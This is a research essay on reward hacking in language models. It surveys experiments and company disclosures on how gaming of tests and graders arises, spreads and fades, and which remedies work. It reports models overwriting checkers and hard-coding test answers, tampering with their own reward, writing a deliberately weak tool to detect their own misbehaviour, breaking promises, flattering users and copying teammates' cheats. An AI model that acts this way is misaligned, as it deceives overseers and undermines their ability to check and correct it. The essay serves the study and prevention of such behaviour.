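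The written reasoning changed in a similar way. In one example, the model at step 40 submitted an object that counts as equal to anything and treated this as a correct solution. By step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. EleutherAI saw the same shift when it trained another model to imitate exploits. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 62.5 per cent of the exploits didn't mention cheating or bypassing anything, and later this fell to 16.7 per cent. The model was learning by imitation rather than RL, and the early checkpoint had only 56 exploits to examine, but the result suggests that gaming can begin by accident and look deliberate only once it's common.

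Score inflation in Chicago built up over four years, and its curve looks different partly because it is an average. Suppose gaming goes from absent to constant within 20 steps in each of ten training runs, starting at step 20 in the first run, step 40 in the second, and so on up to step 200. The average across all ten runs takes 200 steps to rise, although no single run took more than 20. A school district's score is an average over thousands of teachers, so its slow rise doesn't show that each teacher changed slowly. When Chicago's schools all faced the same new promotion rule at once, the share of pupils repeating a year jumped.

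The curves also end at very different heights. Jacob and Levitt found cheating in only a few per cent of Chicago's classrooms, while Phi-4-mini ended up gaming nearly every problem. Teachers differed in their scruples and in how much they feared getting caught, and many had little to gain from cheating. All of a model's rollouts come from the same weights, so a trick that earns reward can spread to almost all of them.

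## Experiments that close the loophole or change the reward of a trained model

Phi-4-mini gamed almost every programming problem by the end of its training, but the experiment stopped there. To find out whether gaming fades, researchers have to change something and keep measuring. Some have retrained models that already gamed. Others have changed the instructions, penalised gaming, patched the loophole or replaced the grader. Many of them made the change before gaming had become common, so their results are better evidence about how to prevent gaming than about whether it fades.

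### Training the gaming away

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early Anthropic study using models that are now old, trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded agreeing with the user's political views, and a later one rewarded marking unfinished checklist items as done. Finally, the model was able to edit a version of the code that set its own reward. It had not been trained to edit this code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14 per cent). A model without the earlier training never tried in 100,000 trials.

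The researchers then trained away the flattery from the first task. Correcting this mild form of gaming also reduced a serious one. The model tampered with its reward much less often, but still significantly more often than the model that had never learned to cheat. General training in harmlessness made no significant difference. The setup was artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was in training and had deliberately rewarded dishonesty.

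Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, from Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more realistic experiment in November 2025. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they took a model that had only learned to predict text, taught it about some coding tricks, and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses. When the model learned to game the tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour.

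They then gave the model standard safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat, with people's preferences between answers supplying the reward. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to get something done, and still sabotaged the research code. A developer who tested only its chat answers would have thought the retraining had worked.

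This is roughly what the learning equation predicts, since chat prompts gave the model no practice at agentic tasks. But the behaviour that persisted was the wider misconduct, so the experiment doesn't show how long the model would have kept trying its coding tricks if they had stopped working.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked:

1. They closed the loopholes in the training tasks, so that the model couldn't learn to game them.
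2. They made the safety training more diverse.
3. They told the model during training that gaming was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

Only the diverse safety training can be used on a model that already games its reward, since the other two have to be in place while the model is learning. Deleting the gamed examples from the training data did not help. Making the tricks fail half the time roughly halved the effect, which suggests that developers can benefit from closing only some of their loopholes.

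The wider misconduct may depend on details of Anthropic's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Most of their models learned to game, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. When given a chance to frame a colleague, two runs of the same small model, which differed only in random seed, did so 65 and 39 per cent of the time, while other models that had learned to game rarely did.

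### Permission to game

Inoculation prompting tells a model to do what the developer wants to prevent. In the Anthropic experiment, the model still learned to game, but its other behaviour was almost as good as before. Mowshowitz's explanation is that a model that games against its developer's wishes learns to act against those wishes in general, but doesn't learn this when gaming is permitted.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether permission also limits the gaming itself. They had already found that gaming carried over from their arithmetic game to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were gamed rose from 3 per cent before any of the training to 38 per cent after it, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

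Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checker in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it switched to writing programs that returned whatever the visible tests expected. For example, one problem asked for the largest number that divides $n$ and is smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a program that always returns 1. Protecting the checker would have prevented the rewriting but not the hard-coded answers.

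Next, Khalifa and colleagues trained the models with an extra passage in every prompt, which explained that the model could make the test pass by overriding the checker. The models did this in nearly every rollout. When the researchers removed the passage after training, gaming almost disappeared in both models they tested. The models had learned to game only when the prompt described the loophole.

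That makes it one of the clearest cases of gaming that stops on command, and reward had little to do with the change. The loophole was still open, and exploiting it would still have passed the check, but the weights were fixed by then, so the models had no chance to rediscover the trick. If training had continued without the passage, gaming could well have returned. Golechha and colleagues also tried several versions of the prompt. Their model learned to game under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked it to. The effect on other misbehaviour was less clear than in Anthropic's experiment.

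### Honest answers that teach gaming

Azarbal and colleagues found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training a model on honest answers can make it game more later. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case one, and the model did so in 28 per cent of its answers.

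Azarbal and colleagues discarded the answers that gamed the tests and kept 146 honest ones, many of which they checked by hand. They then trained the model to imitate its honest answers, but removed the instruction to pass the tests by any means. After this training, the model gamed new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in during training, the model gamed less.

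The likely reason is that the model also imitated the reasoning before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers and noticed that a test expected the wrong result. It considered a workaround and then wrote a correct program. Training on this example teaches the model to write the correct program, but also to think about workarounds when nobody has suggested one.

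The same 146 answers raised gaming in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed a lot to begin with. A model that already thinks about workarounds has little to learn from the reasoning and more from the honest endings. Training on such answers therefore risks increasing gaming in a model that rarely games, but it may still help to correct one that often does. The evidence comes from a single type of task and from imitation, not RL. Azarbal and colleagues also didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct check of their explanation.

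This may be why deleting gamed examples didn't help in the Anthropic experiment, where the remaining examples came from a model that had learned to game. When Khalifa and colleagues removed o4-mini's few cheating solutions before the imitation stage, however, gaming stayed near zero throughout the later RL, even though the loophole was open. Nobody had encouraged o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained less reasoning about how to cheat.

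*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that collects a model's answers to a prompt that discourages gaming, then trains the model on those answers as if they had come from a prompt that allowed it. Models trained this way learned less gaming, even though the flawed reward stayed the same.

### Penalties

Penalising gaming changes the reward directly. Khalifa and colleagues gave a correct solution a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and a gamed one $1 - p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a gamed solution earned 0.25, more than an honest failure.

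Such a penalty may have no effect, depending on the other rollouts of the same task. The table shows the advantage of one gamed rollout in a group of eight, calculated with the earlier formula but leaving out a small reward for correct formatting.

| Honest successes among the other seven | Advantage of gaming, no penalty | Advantage of gaming, penalty of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
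| 1 | +1.73 | +0.28 |
| 2 | +1.29 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +0.77 | −0.59 |

On a problem that the model never solves honestly, the penalty has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. With two honest successes, training starts to discourage gaming. A partial penalty therefore works only if the model sometimes solves the problem honestly, so it will probably fail on the hardest problems, where the incentive to game is strongest.

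In the arithmetic game, which the model could solve honestly, all three penalties kept gaming below 20 per cent while honest performance kept improving. The larger penalties worked better and also reduced the gaming that carried over to HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent. Forbidding gaming in the prompt reduced it faster but badly hurt performance. The share of correct solutions fell to zero with a strict warning and settled near 40 per cent with a milder one. All of these runs began just after the imitation stage, when the model still gamed very rarely. Nobody applied the penalty to a model that already gamed 96 per cent of the time, for which the learning equation predicts a much slower decline in gaming.

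Penalties achieved less in a study by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules with known loopholes, removed the amendments that had closed them, and trained Qwen3-30B to write plans that would score well under the unamended rules. Another model worked out what each plan would achieve. In a task that rewarded cheap air travel, the trained model suggested buying a ticket to a more distant city, which can cost less, and getting off at the stopover. Across all 32 sets of rules, its plans exploited 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed.

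Liu and colleagues then multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every gamed solution they detected, but the penalties in Liu and colleagues' rules applied only to particular bad outcomes, so increasing them had no effect on a plan that avoided those outcomes. For instance, an airline could confiscate a traveller's air miles, so the model advised travellers not to link their frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings.

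### Blocking one trick at a time

Liu and colleagues also patched the rules during training. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a sentence banning it to the prompt, and any later plan that broke the ban earned nothing. In five of the tasks, they did this for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. In the tasks on drug patents and credit cards, later plans used the same underlying exploit in a form that complied with the wording of the bans.

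The patent task shows how the bans accumulated. American law delays a cheaper generic drug for 30 months if the original maker sues over a patent, and companies used to get several delays in a row. The first ban in the task limited companies to one delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next bans covered paying competitors to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could be challenged in court. Later bans resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

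This looks like displacement, but the experiment encouraged the model to keep searching by giving a higher reward to a plan that beat the best score so far. The model had also probably read about the real loopholes before the experiment. In 20 tasks set in invented worlds, drawing many plans from the untrained model found 61 per cent of the planted loopholes, while training found 52 per cent. The stronger result is that banning the visible form of an exploit leaves the reward for it in place. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploitation continues unless someone fixes the reward itself.

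Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-35B to reply to patients in counselling sessions, scoring its replies with a reward model that had learned from psychologists' judgements which replies people prefer. They used a separate benchmark, MindEval, as the audit measure. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", and many closed with a question offering two options. After a similar run on short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

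Baldo and colleagues listed these habits and built about 15,000 new pairs of replies, each with a good reply that avoided the habits and another that had at least one. They added these pairs to the 30,000 examples the reward model had learned from, retrained it, and used it to train the counsellor again. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, but the new habits were mostly different from the old ones.

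Officials at the US Department of Labor had a similar experience when they revised their employment measures. But the same job-training managers were there before and after each revision, whereas Baldo and colleagues compared separate training runs. Their comparison therefore shows that the repaired reward still had plenty of loopholes, but not that a model blocked from one trick switches to another. The repair may also have been too small to matter, since the old and new reward models picked the preferred reply equally often in tests, about 78.5 per cent of the time.

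Their other method worked better. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of rollouts, looked for habits that seemed to be rewarded, and could add one new penalty to the reward. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted until the end of training, much as expected from the learning equation for a behaviour that training can reduce but never eliminate. Replies still showed between one and two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties.

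Outside language models, repairing the reward has worked well in some tests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used simulated tasks such as traffic control, where a reward for average speed can lead cars to block others from joining the road. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, compares its behaviour with that of a safer policy, and uses preferences between the two to correct the reward where it is too generous. It then trains a policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. This matched or beat the alternatives tested, including learning a new reward from scratch. A few corrections can be enough in these tasks, but that is much less likely when the reward has to capture what makes a good counsellor.

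### Gaming that continues with fixed weights

A released model can't learn from reward in the way described so far, but it can remember what happened earlier in the same session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a few guesses in each game to find a five-letter word. The models remembered all the earlier games and could browse files, one of which contained the answer. Some played several games before they opened that file. Models that had opened it once almost always opened it again.

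Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a more ordinary explanation is that the model had to find the file the first time and knew where to look afterwards. The sessions in which a model cheated once may also be the ones in which it was more willing to cheat from the start. Cheating was rewarded throughout, so the result doesn't show whether it persists once the reward is removed.

A separate experiment varied the stakes described in the prompt. Some prompts only told the model to win, while others warned that it would be replaced if it lost. The threat made little difference to how often models cheated, and Claude and Gemini models cheated slightly less under it. Forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models but didn't end it. Telling a model that the stakes are high is a weak substitute for rewarding it, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of higher stakes in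 training.

Models can also pick up gaming from each other. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, teams of AI agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test and were told not to write code around it. Each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' programs. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated when the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

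Vaid then changed what happened to the teammate's cheat. The rows below come from different experiments with the same model.

| What the agent saw in the record | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Nothing | 6% |

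Rejecting the cheat clearly helped, but about a third of agents still copied it when they could see that it had been rejected. Vaid suggests two reasons why a visible cheat spreads. An accepted cheat works as permission, and any cheat, even a rejected one, shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. There is evidence for both. Cheating among agents working alone rose to 44 per cent when they were given a single sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted, though the sentence didn't show them how to cheat. The agents that copied rejected cheats had no permission, so they probably copied them for the method.

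The effect depended heavily on memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty record. If they continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated, hardly more than the 32 per cent. In New York, too, a department's unusual rate of score inflation mostly disappeared if all its teachers left. For a model with fixed weights, starting a new conversation has much the same effect as replacing all the teachers.

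Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Warnings from honest teammates helped, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted.

### Does a suppressed trick come back faster?

None of these experiments closed a loophole, waited for the gaming to stop, then reopened the same loophole and measured how quickly the gaming returned. They therefore don't test the learning equation's prediction that a trick returns faster than it first spread only if suppression left it more common than it was at the start.

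The closest observation came by accident, in several of Golechha and colleagues' long training runs. The model learned to game, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then learned to game again, "more robustly". The loophole was open the whole time, and honest performance collapsed along with the gaming, so something had probably gone wrong with the training in general. Golechha and colleagues don't know what caused the collapse.

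Baldo and colleagues may have unintentionally come close to a proper test. Their system dropped a penalty as soon as no sampled reply triggered it, so the old habit could earn its full reward again. They report how common each habit was while its penalty was active and at the end of training, but these measurements are too far apart to show when any habit returned. If they kept the replies from the steps in between, they could measure how long each habit took to return and compare that with how long it first took to spread.

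## Whether a trained model follows its grader or repeats what it learned

When developers close a loophole, further training gradually makes the old trick rarer. But a model might also change its behavior without further training, if it can tell from its instructions and surroundings what its current grader rewards. Whether it does depends on what it learned under the old reward regime. If it learned to work out what its grader rewards, it should change as soon as its context suggests that the grader has changed, even if the grader hasn't. If it learned to overwrite test files, it should keep overwriting them until training makes this less likely. The first possibility corresponds to the cost-benefit explanation of gaming and the second to the habit explanation.

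### One model and two new tasks

Suppose a coding model often passed its training tasks by overwriting the test file. Its weights are now fixed, and it gets two new tasks. In one, the test file is locked and a note in the folder says so. In the other, the model can still edit the file, but the instructions say nobody will run the tests and an engineer will read the code.

| Task | A model that follows its grader | A model that repeats what it learned |
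|---|---|---|
| The test file is visibly locked | Solves the problem or looks for another loophole | Tries to overwrite the file, unless it learned to do this only with unlocked files |
| The file is open, but the tests don't count | Leaves the tests alone and writes code that the engineer will like | Overwrites the file |

Locking the file is a poor way to tell whether a model follows its grader, because habits can depend on cues. A model that learned to overwrite only unlocked files will stop when the file is locked, even if it has no representation of a grader. Leaving the file unlocked and removing only the reward is more informative, because the model can still do everything it did before. But this works only if the model treats the instructions as true. If it treats the tests as possibly still counting, it may overwrite them to satisfy the grader.

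The online essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that people learn from feedback and act towards a goal at the same time. Fixed weights therefore make the comparison cleaner for a model than it would be for people.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but it has never earned a reward by thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner also compared training with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care about food and friends.

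Unlike this robot, language models have read about graders and test suites before RL begins, so a model may already reason about what the tests check, and reward can strengthen that reasoning. Turner later accepted this point and came to think reward-driven models more likely than he had in 2022, though he still didn't expect ordinary RL to produce them. The writer Gwern disagreed more strongly, arguing that reward is the goal for a broad range of RL methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, recounts his argument and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

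Training on a variety of tasks may also favour reward-driven models. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with a different loophole. Any one trick earns a reward on one kind of task, but working out what the grader checks helps on all 100. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect more RL to favour models that track their graders. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes models that move from a single loophole to whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to improve. But trying to do the task also helps on all 100 kinds, as long as honest work often succeeds. Turner had similarly argued that training favours anything that reliably goes along with reward.

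Part of this dispute is about definitions. Turner meant a model that reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can only do one. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more loosely, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Under their definition, the model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to get something else. Either kind of model would change its behaviour when it believed the grader had changed, so the looser definition is the useful one for predicting how models react to a new reward regime.

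*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, gives an extreme example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training alone may not reveal which kind of model it has produced. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the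 coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where an agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When they then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

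Both agents repeated behaviour that was no longer rewarded, as the habit explanation predicts. But they had learned only from the games' pixels, which couldn't have taught them what a grader was, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether a language model would follow one.

The coin problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

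The same approach is less useful against reward-seeking. If a developer adds tasks on which gaming earns no reward, a model that games out of habit will lose reward on them and gradually stop. But a model that follows its grader will recognise that gaming earns no reward there and won't try it, so training has no gaming to correct.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test whether a model follows its grader or repeats what it learned, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed models' beliefs about what the grader prefers. They trained the models on invented articles, memos and textbooks that described the preferences as fact. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so the models had nothing to imitate. The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preferences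 in the prompt, because some models treated such statements as a trap and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted to see.

One copy of the model might learn from a set of documents that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for tasks that don't mention these preferences, and the researchers compare how often they use comprehensions.

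The documents need to include an opponent whose preference conflicts with the grader's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models acted as if others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using comprehensions.

A simple calculation shows why the comparison isolates grader-following from habit. Suppose a model follows the grader in a share $w_G$ of its attempts and the opponent in a share $w_D$. In the rest it acts from habit, which produces comprehensions at a rate $h$. The two copies then use comprehensions at the rates

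$$R_1 = w_G + (1 - w_G - w_D)h \quad \text{and} \quad R_2 = w_D + (1 - w_G - w_D)h.$$

The habit term is the same in $R_1$ and $R_2$, so the gap $R_1 - R_2$ is $w_G - w_D$. A model that acts only from habit has a gap of zero, but so does a model that follows the grader and the opponent equally often, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is acting from habit.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an older OpenAI model, without any safety training. They tested three style choices, including single or double quotation marks, for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps among those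 three changed much less.

Another test measured honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

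| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the calculation above, the late checkpoint followed the grader in at least 78 per cent of its attempts. Its rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so even then it behaved as if finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

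The method also worked on two models that others had trained to game their tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied them, and they were based on the openly available GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS and 86 for the version trained to game its tests. For Kimi, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had changed more than a few specific habits.

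To check that the method could identify other loyalties, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, it showed that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think the training was too weak, since this version favoured users more than the original model had.

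The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before models used the new beliefs reliably, so finding no gap in another model would mean little. Training on documents can also have unintended effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. This effect doesn't explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger at the late checkpoint.

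### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an attempt to deliberately produce a reward-seeking model. The researchers trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's own RL environments. Models had gamed some of these in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well, and in simulations it took seriously harmful actions to do so, including tampering with its own reward. The same model before this training and several released Anthropic models did not go as far in the same cybersecurity simulations.

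Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger reported the full experiment in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. The model's rate of gaming rose from 37 to 97 per cent when a task was impossible to do honestly, and it was also more likely to misbehave when there were signs that a grader was present. In other situations it behaved fairly normally, and an automated audit rated its general conduct slightly better than before the training. It pursued the reward for the task at hand and didn't seem to plan for rewards on later tasks. When it had to judge its own gamed work from the outside, it recognised the work as reward hacking.

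The model's sensitivity to signs of a grader suggests that it was following one, but the 80 environments probably contained such signs too, so the signs may just have triggered a habit. The jump in gaming on impossible tasks is also ambiguous. A model that follows its grader would game these tasks because nothing else earns a reward. But RL also reinforces gaming most strongly where honest attempts fail, so a model could learn to game whenever a task looks impossible, without thinking about the grader.

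The range of the model's misbehaviour is better evidence of reward-seeking. For example, it gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, which it is unlikely to have practised in environments chosen because they were exploitable. However, another language model simulated the results of its actions in these tests, and the tested model may have treated them as a game. Anthropic also found that training aimed at good behaviour could substantially reduce both gaming and reward-seeking, so the effect of the 80 flawed environments depends on what else the training includes.

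### Many tricks but little searching

Joey Yudelson, Vladimir Ivanov and Ryan Greenblatt found a much weaker drive when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Nobody told the models about the loopholes, but both learned to game the tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. One of its tricks was to replace the program that ran the tests' commands with a dummy that always reported success.

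The models also gamed unfamiliar tasks more than before, but unevenly. In one maze task, they could have found a flaw to exploit by reading the file that set the reward. They seldom looked, but they usually exploited the flaw when they found it. On other new tasks, they tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. Yudelson and colleagues concluded that the models had learned many ways to game tasks but only a weak tendency to use them. The models showed almost no misbehaviour on tests without a clear reward.

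When a stern warning never to game the tests was added partway through training, gaming dropped briefly and then recovered. The models didn't mention the warning in their reasoning. The grader hadn't changed, so a model that followed only its grader would have kept gaming. The warning evidently had some influence of its own until training, which still rewarded gaming, taught the models to ignore it.

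These results may understate the effect of longer training. Nearly all the tasks involved software, Kimi was hard to train, and a small penalty for long answers may have reduced the models' exploration.

A smaller model showed the same unevenness. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20b on some of the same environments, then tested it on programming problems it could pass only by gaming, because the tests contradicted the instructions. Its rate of gaming rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of problems but only slightly on another. They also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. These versions still learned to game the coding tasks, and what they learned in conversation didn't carry over to code even when part of the training continued to reward them for following the rules in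 conversation.

A model may also be able to find loopholes but rarely exploit them unless asked. After EleutherAI trained two models to imitate exploits, both found about 35 per cent of exploits across 13 new kinds when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 per cent.

### Which mixture fits the evidence

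A model can follow a grader whose preferences it knows and still make little effort to discover them. The weak drive that Yudelson and colleagues found can therefore be consistent with the 86-point gap in Redwood's version of GPT-OSS 120b, which started from the same model. Højmark and colleagues had already taught their models what the grader wanted, and the models only had to change their coding style to please it. In the maze, a model first had to search for the reward file.

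The evidence fits a mixture of habit and reward-seeking better than either alone. Models seem to learn tricks that they use mainly in familiar situations. This would explain why they left easy rewards unclaimed on unfamiliar tasks, which reward-seeking alone can't. They also seem to learn a tendency to follow the grader when its preferences are obvious, since habit alone can't explain why the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about the grader. In the o3 run this tendency grew with more RL, but its strength varies a lot between models, as the much smaller gap for Kimi shows.

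Given the open test file from the thought experiment, the late o3 checkpoint would therefore probably leave the tests alone if it believed they didn't count. Redwood's version of Kimi would be more likely to overwrite them anyway. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment, so both predictions are extrapolations from coding style and promises.

If gaming falls suddenly after a developer changes the reward regime, the model may have lost the habit, or it may only have concluded that gaming no longer earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, would look honest to a developer who tested it only while it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

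## What AI companies' own training runs show over time

AI companies change their models' rewards far more often than governments change school tests, and some have begun to publish what happened. These disclosures describe real changes in rewards for much larger models than most experiments use, but the companies did not train second copies under the old rewards for comparison.

### A new reward signal in ChatGPT

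On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and three days later OpenAI started to restore the previous version. In a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had changed the mix of rewards, partly by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

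A small change in such a mix can reverse which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings, while a frank reply scores 0.8 and 0.6. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, flattery scores $0.6 + 0.3w$ overall and frankness scores $0.8 - 0.2w$, so flattery scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.4. With these invented numbers, a developer who raised the weight from 0.35 to 0.45 would switch from reinforcing frankness to reinforcing flattery.

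OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The user trial couldn't serve as an audit measure because it measured users' approval, which was now part of the reward.

The update very likely caused the flattery, given the timing. But it changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that flattery fades when the reward for it ends, because OpenAI went back to an older model instead of retraining the new one.

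### Three days of training undone

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in February 2025, tended to game its rewards. The company then began building tools to monitor what its models learn during RL.

Anthropic caught a problem sooner a year later, while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Some of the training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments even on tasks that didn't. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible, and resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made before the model had learned these habits.

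Going back to a checkpoint reverses a habit at once, while training it away takes time. Suppose a habit had grown from 1 to 50 per cent of attempts over those three days. By the simple learning equation, an equally strong reward for the opposite behaviour would need another three days to bring it back to 1 per cent. Going back to the checkpoint also removes side effects that nobody has noticed, whereas retraining corrects mainly what the new tasks cover. In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, safety training on chat prompts left misconduct on agentic tasks in place.

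A rollback also erases everything useful the model learned in the same three days. That loss grows with every day the habit goes unnoticed, so it would have been much larger for Sonnet 3.7. A rollback does not change the reward either, so if Anthropic had resumed training on the same tasks, the model would probably have relearned the same habits at about the same speed.

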